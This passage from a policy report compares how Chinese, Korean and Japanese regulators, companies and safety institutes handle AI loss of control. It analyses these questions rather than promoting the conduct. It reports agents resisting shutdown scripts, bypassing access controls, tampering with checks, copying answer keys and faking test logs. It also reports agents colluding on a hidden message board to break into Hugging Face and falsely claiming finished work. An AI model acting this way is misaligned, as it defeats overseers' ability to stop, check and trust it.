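| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Binding, without penalties | None | Cooperate with government policy | 0 |
| Japan, national AI plan | Directs ministries | Not established | No direct duty | Open |

A developer's testers might discover, a week before release, that a new model rewrites the script meant to shut it down. In China, they could show a sceptical manager that version 3.0 describes almost exactly this behaviour, which would help convince the manager that it matters, and they would know that a regulator might ask about it. In Japan, they could cite the principle of controllability, but the manager could answer that the company controls the model well enough for its intended purpose. In both countries, somebody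 at the company would still have to decide whether to postpone the release, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

The claim is partly right for China. TC260 has already described the behaviour, so a company doesn't need to write its own description. It could adopt TC260's list in one sentence, then say who can halt a release and which test result would make them do it. The framework can't supply those details because they differ from company to company. Such a statement is more necessary because the framework gives companies the main responsibility.

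The claim does not hold for Japan, where companies and the government each leave it to the other to address loss of control. Several companies take their risk categories partly from the government's guidelines, while the government lets companies work out specific measures voluntarily. The ministries plan to keep updating the guidelines, so the next version could include a sentence about AI that resists being stopped.

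## Whether East Asian models are capable enough for the risk to arise

Being behind the frontier is no longer a convincing reason for China's leading developers not to name loss of control in their codes yet. Their models trail the best American ones by months, and DeepSeek has already found its agents trying to bypass access controls during training. The reason is stronger for Korean and Japanese companies that train smaller models, but those companies can also build services on another developer's more capable model.

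### How far behind the models are

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. It combined results from 16 benchmarks in much the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the two determine the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

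CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times as high.

The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report imply a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because it fixed its tests in advance and some of them are not public, so developers could not have tuned a model to them. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but the research institute Epoch AI found a similar gap. From 2023 to December 2025, it found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

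It's less clear how fast the gap is closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. On the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader in July. The programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) gives the same gap for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. But by early December that model was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model's own score had also dropped, from 55 to about 46, so the index itself may have changed.

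Measured in months, the gap between Chinese and American models is not clearly narrowing. Chinese developers seem to catch up with one generation of American models at about the time the next one appears.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat every American model on a test of website code and did far worse on expert mathematics. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, also reports a wide gap on a coding test that requires senior judgement.

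| Test | Chinese model | Its score | Leading US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, public test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 81% |
| Software engineering, non-public test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 78% |
| Hardest expert mathematics | Kimi K3 | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Coding that requires senior judgement | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 50.6% |

Korean and Japanese models trail the best Chinese ones. In July 2026 only six companies, four American and two Chinese, had a model that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index. The leading model scored 60, so the best Korean or Japanese model was at least ten points behind.

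But a company well behind the leaders can still have a model capable of worrying behaviour. The shutdown experiments that CAICT described involved OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from the first half of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 scores about 143 and o3 about 147. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores about 145, and CAISI rates DeepSeek's V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5, which scores 150. So by spring 2026 the best Chinese model was more capable overall than both models that had resisted shutdown. Whether it would also resist shutdown depends on how DeepSeek trained it, which a general index doesn't measure. If the eight-month lag holds, then in about March 2027 Chinese models will match the general ability of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

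### What Chinese models have done

In the July 2025 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's risk report (Liu and colleagues), no model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. No model crossed even the yellow, early-warning line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were below the yellow line, but certain reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) were above it. The sample included Chinese and foreign models, so the results describe the field more than they describe China.

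These results are also old. The February 2026 edition (Liu and colleagues) uses more complex scenarios and adds "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. A company that tests a model only once, before release, could miss this, because the agent may behave differently six months later.

The DeepSeek paper is more telling, because DeepSeek was trying to train useful agents and wasn't looking for bad behaviour. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in which DeepSeek trains and tests its models. Its list of engineering requirements includes "Agent execution is untrustworthy", an assumption that DeepSeek's engineers have reasons to build into their system.

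Some agents looked for leftover answers in the platform's files and logs instead of solving their tasks. They tried to forge requests from users, and they tampered with a system program to get past checks. After DeepSeek restricted what the agents could access, one of them tried to get around the restriction with an obscure file-system function, damaging the file system so badly that it shut down. Other agents scanned the network for finished solutions.

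Huang and colleagues distinguish these cases from ordinary accidents, such as an agent that crashed a machine's operating system by searching every file on it. The attempts to get answers are a clear example of one of the four signs, gaining unauthorized access. They are also a mild example of deceiving testers, since an agent that copies an answer gets credit for work it didn't do. None of these agents copied itself elsewhere or resisted shutdown.

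The examples show that DeepSeek's models can do these things, but they don't include a rate, and the models may do them very rarely. One part of DeepSeek's platform runs about three million sandboxes a day, so even a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would turn up about three times a day.

In September 2026, the month the paper appeared, Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers could not yet feel the risk, but at least one of them evidently could.

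### The Kimi K3 dispute

Frontier Security's report on Kimi K3 got more attention but is weaker evidence. The company was testing the model with software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 went online, downloaded the answer key and read the solution from it. It did not break into anything. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that Frontier Security itself said the model exploited a misconfiguration, not an unknown software flaw.

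UK AISI objects to the word "escape". Its software lets users choose how strictly to isolate a model, and the institute says the access resulted from particular configuration choices, according to Forkast. Frontier Security says it used what it understood to be the default.

If UK AISI is right, nothing blocked Kimi K3's access, so the model would still have cheated but would hardly have gained unauthorised access. Frontier Security also warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Chinese models in particular.

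*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a better guide to what Kimi K3 could do if it went wrong. The two institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in web browser software and asked it to build working attacks. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

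UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself when somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. Still, an agent that can sometimes complete such an attack on request has an ability that loss of control would require.

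That ability is spreading among Chinese developers. Willison cites a September 2026 test in which Anthropic had models attack software from its internal benchmark. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%. GLM-5.2, released three months earlier, had never done so.

Chinese developers have started to respond. Moonshot deliberately limited the upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). In November, three people at Zhipu (now Z.AI) joined Concordia AI in writing a framework for models with public weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). EconoTimes also reports on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, based on how they compare with the strongest open model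 and with the global frontier. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek has adopted a version of the capability view, with stricter rules as its models get closer to the frontier. That is more defensible than silence, because the tiers establish in advance when the exemption ends.

### Sakana AI's self-improving systems

None of the incidents above involves a Japanese model. The most relevant Japanese evidence is older. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Sakana AI and its academic partners, describes a system that thinks up research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In one run, the system changed its code so that it kept relaunching itself until people had to step in. In another, when its experiments hit a time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

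The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, rewrites its own agent software and keeps the versions that do better. It raised its score on a standard software engineering test from 20% to 50%. It also faked a log of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking fewer results, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes.

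These incidents were minor. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox and could trace what it had changed, and restarting a script is far less serious than copying oneself to a hidden server. But the Darwin Gödel Machine ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is weak by today's standards. Sakana AI got a system that tampered with its tests without having a frontier model of its own, by giving another company's model permission to edit code and a score to improve.

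### Building services on other companies' models

Many Korean and Japanese companies are in a similar position, but they use AI in shops and banks rather than in research. A shopping company, for example, might license an American or Chinese model and give it access to customers' accounts and payment cards. Under the capability view, that company would not need to address loss of control, because it trains nothing near the frontier.

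But access is one of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control, and the shopping company decides how much access the model gets. *Agent-Fence* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in agents, makes the related point that the main failures are shifting from unsafe text to unsafe actions, which are carried out "with the wrong authority" and have consequences that add up over many steps. The company that builds the service grants that authority, so part of the risk does pass to it.

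How much control passes to an agent depends on its permissions. An agent that can spend up to 100,000 won in one shop could waste a customer's money, but the company can cancel the card and refund the customer, so this isn't loss of control under any definition used here. The risk is more serious if the agent can open new accounts, hand its permissions to other agents or use a password that works elsewhere, because switching off the original agent may not undo what it has set up.

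The developer is still better placed to test for deception, since a retailer lacks the staff and access to do so. But some of the best precautions don't require any understanding of the model. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent can pass on only permissions it already has, and only within its project's limits. Each sandbox can reach only the network addresses listed for its task. Huang and colleagues warn that their access controls solve only part of the problem, but a bank could adopt similar ones for an agent whose training it knows nothing about. The bank could then set out in its AI code who grants permissions to agents and who can withdraw them.

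Public weights make the risk more pressing, because if something goes wrong with a company's own copy of a model, only that company can switch it off. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, so a company in Seoul or Osaka can run a model close to the leading ones on its own machines. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B is smaller than LG's EXAONE 4.0, but Willison reports that Qwen scored within a point of the far larger GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

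### The measurement that would settle it

Testers would need to measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions in ordinary work, when nobody has told it to succeed at all costs, and how often an operator's order to stop then fails. Additional general benchmarks won't settle the question. Testers would also need to run the same model with narrow and with broad permissions. If the rates hardly change, the developer is mostly responsible for the problem, but if they rise steeply with broader permissions, service companies are responsible for much of it.

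Such a test needs many runs. If an agent behaves well in all of n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. Ten clean runs can't exclude a rate of one in five. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles a million agent tasks a day would have 100 violations a day, and ruling that rate out would take about 30,000 clean runs. Few retailers could afford this for every model update, but DeepSeek runs that many sandboxes in about 15 minutes.

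## Whether written commitments change what companies do

Written commitments have changed what AI companies publish. It is much harder to tell whether they change what companies do with a model, mostly because few commitments are specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach. Of the four views, the responsibility view depends most on whether commitments change what companies do.

### Who signed in Seoul, and who published

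The Seoul commitments are a fair test because they came with a task and a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, and MLex (2025) reports that it was expected before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

The official list of signatories, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has 20 companies, five of them East Asian and none Japanese. The original 16, from 21 May 2024, also appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* and include Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI were added on 7 February 2025, together with Nvidia and Magic from the United States.

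LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are not on the list. They signed only the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies announced at a side event of the summit, according to The Korea Times (2024). When a Korean company refers to its "Seoul pledge", it may well mean that one.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework, including 11 of the 15 from outside East Asia but only one of the five from East Asia. That one was Naver, which did so in less than a month. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Samsung separately, with a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of a server. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing.

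AI Frontiers reached the same conclusion about the Chinese signatories in 2025, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. MiniMax and 01.AI missed the Paris deadline, but they had signed only on the Friday before the summit began on Monday. Zhipu, which had more time, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Three of its staff have since helped to write a framework for open-weight models, but this does not commit the company to following it.

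Naver's compliance with the Seoul commitments has also become doubtful. The commitments include setting a level at which a risk becomes intolerable and a rule for holding a product back, and Naver's second framework has neither.

### What Chinese companies disclosed at home

Chinese companies responded much better to a request from a Chinese institution. Eighteen signatories of the Chinese commitments, apparently including DeepSeek, reported on their progress in July 2025.

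CAICT published a website listing 43 practices that the companies disclosed. Topics include the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. If each of the 18 companies had reported one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. Either many companies reported nothing for some commitments, or CAICT published only a selection.

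CAICT does not name loss of control among its topics, though a red-teaming exercise or a baseline could cover it. Nobody seems to have checked the disclosures. CAICT writes that the industry could in future use testing to check that companies' disclosures are true.

Zhipu and MiniMax signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, so Chinese companies don't simply ignore whatever they sign. Describing a safety team is easier than publishing a limit, because it takes an afternoon and will never delay a product, whereas a limit might. It probably also helped that CAICT, part of the industry ministry, asked for the information and set a deadline. But the disclosures don't show that anyone changed their conduct, because a company that already had a safety team in 2023 would report the same thing as one that created it to meet the commitments.

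### Naver's quarterly assessments

Naver's promise to carry out assessments every quarter, reported in Eastern Mirror's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* (2024), was the most precise of any company in the region. Eight assessments would have come due between June 2024 and July 2026, when Naver dropped the schedule in version 2.0 of the framework. Naver does not appear to have published a result from any of them.

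Naver promised to assess its systems but did not promise to publish the results, so the lack of published results isn't a breach. Outsiders can't tell whether it carried out all eight quarterly assessments and found nothing, carried out none, or decided that none of its models was advanced enough to count as "frontier", in which case no assessment was due.

METR counts Naver among the nine companies, out of 12, whose policies set out how often they evaluate their models. This puts Naver's written policy ahead of those of xAI, Cohere and Nvidia on this point. But a timetable is of little use to outsiders if the company has no duty to report. Naver has published some figures on how it applies version 2.0, but they don't show what happened under the earlier promise.

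### What independent raters found

Two sets of ratings include East Asian developers, and neither covers a Japanese one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver got 10%, the second-lowest score. The median was 18%, and the highest score was Anthropic's 34%. Naver did best on governance, with 18%, which fits the route to the board it described in 2024. It got 7% or 8% in each of the other areas, which were finding, analysing and treating risks.

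These percentages measure how much a company has committed to in writing, not how safe its models are. The standard is also deliberately high. A framework that combined the best provisions of all 12 would reach only 54%. The third-place score, for the Emirati company G42, deserves some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write G42's framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, rates companies more broadly. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They received a briefing on Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by Western disclosure habits. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

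| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
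| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Signing alone seems to make no difference. Zhipu signed in Seoul and Alibaba didn't, yet their scores are nearly equal. The two companies that signed without publishing average 0.61, while the two that never signed average 0.67. Zhipu's chief executive also signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. No leader of any other company in the table signed it.

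Companies that published a framework score higher, at 1.78 on average, but this is weak evidence that frameworks work. The index gives credit for having one, so part of the gap is automatic. The publishers are also mostly rich American companies that employ many safety researchers, which may raise their scores as well. xAI published a framework and still failed. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't, so some of their low marks may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than bad practice.

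The experts criticized the view that existential safety should be left to the state. The institute told all three Chinese companies that relying entirely on government guidance for it amounts to "complete passivity".

### OpenAI's framework and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

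The agents got out even though OpenAI had considered this kind of risk. Few companies have described loss of control in more detail. Stelling and colleagues ranked OpenAI's framework highest of the 12 for classifying known risks, with a score of 63%. The framework divides the dangers of autonomy into four: acting alone over long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards.

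Timing may be part of the explanation, because a framework that mainly governs releases applies too late to stop agents from escaping during a test. In the month of the break-in, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before using it widely inside the company.

The framework may still have been useful. The companies with the most detailed frameworks also tend to have the most capable models, so they would probably have the most serious incidents even if frameworks helped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other incidents its procedures prevented.

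Outsiders can also judge a failure against a written standard. OpenAI can't plausibly argue that nobody had thought of agents undermining safeguards, because it listed that risk itself. This could matter in court. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Moonshot, by contrast, had signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments, so in the argument over its Kimi K3, people disputed whether "escape" was the right word rather than whether the company had broken a promise.

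Written standards also expose gaps. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The law only partly fills this gap. In California, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software platform normally causes neither. The law's clause on deceptive models may apply, depending on exactly what the agents did.

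### When companies rewrite the promise

A company that finds its own standard inconvenient can change it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios reported on this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

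xAI is the most awkward case. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the first event caused the second, but an outsider would reasonably suspect it.

People could notice these retreats only because the earlier texts existed. Likewise, if Naver had not named loss of control in 2024, nobody could have noticed that it stopped doing so in 2026. Publishing promises makes them more embarrassing to abandon, but companies evidently still abandon some of them.

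California has added a stronger incentive, with fines of up to one million dollars each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. None of the Korean, Chinese or Japanese texts compared here sets a fine for such violations. Copying the Californian rule would give companies a reason to make vague promises, because they could be fined for breaking precise ones. A legal minimum for what the framework must contain would reduce that problem.

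### What makes a commitment checkable

Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", because a company that uses them can do nothing and still have kept its word. By that standard hardly anything in the East Asian documents is checkable. For loss of control, a checkable commitment needs roughly the following:

- **A behaviour that someone can test.** "Our AI remains controllable" is not testable, but "the agent stops when an operator orders it to" is.
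- **A result that counts as failure**, which the company fixes before it runs the test.
- **A consequence, and a person who can impose it.** The Chinese commitments have the person but not the consequence.
- **A date for publishing the result, including when the testers find nothing.** Naver's 2024 schedule lacked this.
- **Access for somebody outside the company** who can confirm that the test took place and that the figures are right. CAICT's disclosures lack this.
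- **A record of changes, with reasons.** This should include the reasons for leaving a risk out.

Companies that hold the capability view could meet the last point with little effort. The Canadian developer Cohere, which scored even lower than Naver, at least explains that it excludes autonomy and self-replication because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature. People who disagree can ask Cohere every year whether the research is still too immature. They can't follow up with Naver in this way because it gave no reason.

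A checkable commitment can be short. A company could promise to give its agents 1,000 tasks before each release and every three months afterwards, and to order each agent to stop halfway through. If any agent continued, the company would delay the release until a repeat test had no failures. It would publish the number of failures within 30 days and show the logs to an outside evaluator. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but anyone could see that the company had broken its promise if it published nothing by the deadline.

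## What the region's AI safety institutes test

A company's promise to test for loss of control is more credible if an outsider can check it. AI safety institutes, which are public or state-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks, are the obvious candidates. The Korean and Japanese institutes both name signs of loss of control in their published lists, while most company codes in those countries do not. But neither institute appears to have published a named model's results on any of those signs, and neither can make a company hand over a model.

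### Four bodies without a veto

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Staff | Power to stop a release | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | 27 November 2024 | ETRI, a research institute under the science ministry | Not established | None | None as of August 2026 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | IPA, a government-backed information technology agency | Not established | None | None announced |
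| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| CnAISDA, China | February 2025 | None; a coalition of existing institutions | Not established | None known | Did no testing of its own as of June 2025 |

The Korean and Japanese institutes exist partly to help industry. When the Korean institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to help Korean companies reduce the risks that hold back their global competitiveness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The Japanese director, Murakami Akiko, describes the aim in *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026) as making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Murakami also lists preventing AI incidents that threaten national security or people's lives.

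These aims may not conflict with testing for loss of control, but they make it awkward to publish bad news about a domestic model. The institutes also depend on the companies' goodwill. Kim told ZDNet Korea in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026) that the Korean institute neither approves nor halts releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide how to use it.

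### Japan's eleven viewpoints

Japan's institute mostly tells companies what to test. Its main guide, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第 1.20 版）* (2026), dates from 7 July 2026 and sets out eleven viewpoints for judging whether an AI system is safe. Ten are older:

- toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
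- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

None of these ten is about autonomy, and they were the only ones in the previous version, described in AISI Japan's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10) Summary* (2025). The eleventh, "observation and control" (観測と制御), is new and applies only to AI agents. Observation means watching an agent continuously so that somebody notices if it does unauthorized work. Control means having a way to stop or correct it. AISI Japan explains that precautions at the design stage are not enough because an agent can behave in ways that advance testing did not reveal. Fujitsu's ethics check has this weakness because it relies on design-stage precautions.

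Some of the suggested checks cover whether the company can tell when an agent raises its own level of access, whether it records how many agents are running and what each has done, and whether a person can step in when an agent drifts from its original goal. A count of running agents would expose one that had copied itself, at least if the copies stayed on the company's own systems.

The clearest language about loss of control is in an appendix. To prepare it, the institute's staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026). The resulting list includes agents that

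- get around filters, permissions or monitoring
- overwrite permission settings, or impersonate a user with more access
- copy themselves until their number is out of control
- deliberately give false answers
- pretend to be obedient in order to evade safety devices.

In the first of these entries, the institute warns that an agent could become 制御不能 ("uncontrollable"). The guide draws on the government's business guidelines, but the general principles in those guidelines do not use the term.

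The guide covers autonomy well but deception only in part. Its entry on false answers is about misleading users. A model that deliberately does badly on a safety test would fit under feigned obedience, but the institute doesn't describe that case. It recommends reading the reasoning an agent writes as it works, which is one of the better ways to catch such behaviour. A note adds that some people think that, for safety reasons, companies should not store this text, and suggests encrypting it and opening it only after something has gone wrong.

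The list does not include resistance to shutdown. The institute instead tells companies to test whether their human-intervention and stop functions work. These tests are useful, but they check the stop mechanism more than the agent's behavior. An idle agent that stops when told to might behave differently when it is two minutes from finishing a task and has access to the script that would shut it down.

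Read generously, the guide is at Level 3 on the reading scale, because it names three of the four signs and describes checks relevant to them. Two things limit its effect. The evaluators are mainly the managers who develop or provide the system, though the institute recommends outside experts as a supplement. The guide also mainly covers effects on users and on the systems an agent connects to. It leaves methods for judging effects on the rest of society for later study, although an AI system that nobody could stop would probably do most of its harm there.

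AISI Japan has also released free testing software and data, which its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）* lists among its work for the year to March 2026. The software and data came out before the viewpoint on agents, so a company that relies on them may not yet have a ready-made test for that viewpoint. The institute's other publications in 2026 include guides to health care, data quality and robotics.

### What the Korean institute looks for

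The Korean institute's list is shorter and closer to the definition used here. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* describes its job as identifying risks that need managing at the national level, and gives two examples from international discussions. One is a model that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could "circumvent human oversight" by bypassing safety mechanisms, using manipulation and deception, or replicating itself without human consent.

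The text names deception and self-copying but not resistance to shutdown, though a model that disables its off switch would almost certainly count as circumventing human oversight. The text is at Level 2 because it names the behaviours without attaching a particular test or threshold to them.

*AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (전자신문, 2026), based on reporters' visit to the institute in the autumn, describes tests for cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents. The last category could include attempts to escape or deceive, or only expensive mistakes.

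In the one detailed example, the failures seem to have been mistakes. On 15 June 2026 the institute published the results of a joint test with Singapore on whether agents leak data. According to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026), agents following ordinary instructions sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information through bad judgement. Agents that were good at the task were not necessarily careful with data. Some agents also reported that they had finished a job when they had not run the tools it required.

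The last finding resembles one of the four signs, since a tester who believed the report would be deceived. The institutes treat it as a kind of hallucination, and they may well be right. To tell a lie from an error, testers would have to vary the incentives, for example by checking whether false reports become more common when an honest report would count as failure.

Singapore's institute argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that evaluators should test complete applications, with their tools and safeguards, in realistic conditions. This approach suits testing for loss of control because it takes an agent's permissions into account. But a realistic test will reveal deception only if the testers have included a situation that gives the system a reason to deceive.

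### Results that companies can withhold

The Korean institute published almost nothing about individual models in its first year and a half. Kim said in January 2025 that it would not disclose results, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. The exception was Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, that December. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3. Both models were well over a year old by then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kanana stood against its contemporaries.

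In May 2026 the institute released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. The list included the models' names and the test items but no scores. The institute averaged about one model every 12 days, which fits standard question sets better than long agent trials, though it could have run several evaluations at once.

The institute changed its policy in June, together with the release of the Singapore report. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company objected, and might leave out a model's name on request. The June report already left out names, calling the models A, B and C. People in the industry suspected the earlier secrecy was partly meant to hide how far Korean models trailed foreign ones.

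This is an improvement, but a company with a bad result has a strong reason to refuse publication. If most such companies refuse while most with good results agree, the published results will make models look safer than they are. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing the number of refusals.

Little seems to have followed. In August the science ministry still described Kakao's model as the only commercial one whose results the institute had published, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The ministry presented this as a Korean lead, and said that Japan, Singapore and several others had published no such evaluations. That lead is hard to accept, because the same article mentions a British report on an OpenAI model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and CAISI had already published its evaluation of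 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Korea AISI published another of its forecast reports in September, but it bases these on an analysis of news coverage, not on tests of models. The institute is at least considering loss of control, since in the May edition it named the long-term behaviour of autonomous systems as one of three areas for governance.

### Kim's priorities in November 2026

The main task Kim named in the November interview was getting access to models before their release. Kim said, roughly, that wanting to evaluate a model doesn't mean the company will invite you in, and added that Korea would need both diplomacy and new rules to get access.

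Money Today had reported in August that none of the 42 evaluations took place before release and that Korea had no legal channel for pre-release testing. In the United States, five leading developers take part in CAISI's testing before launch. Kim, however, says the institute ran checks for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. The two accounts are compatible if these checks were on a service about to open, or if they happened after August.

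Agreements with developers have not solved the problem. In June the institute signed one with OpenAI, which was the company's fourth with a national institute, according to Digital Today. The same month, the ministry signed one with Anthropic that includes red-teaming of autonomous agents. Five months later Kim was still asking for access. Japan's agreement with OpenAI covers even less. AISI Japan's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes an agreement to exchange views on evaluation methods and cybersecurity.

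Early access matters most for models with public weights, since nobody can recall those after release.

Kim also wants a test site, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The request is sensible after a year in which agents from several developers broke out of their tests. The institute plans to open a website, possibly as early as the beginning of 2027, where the public can report harm from AI. On 12 November, the institute and the ministry started a group of 80 volunteers who look for faults.

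Much of Kim's concern was that an agent working for one person can harm someone who never used it. Korea's AI Basic Act mostly protects users. Kim proposed human approval before an agent deletes important files or spends money, a second AI to monitor the agent, and logs that show why the agent acted. The monitoring and logs would still help if an agent didn't ask for approval.

### China's coalition

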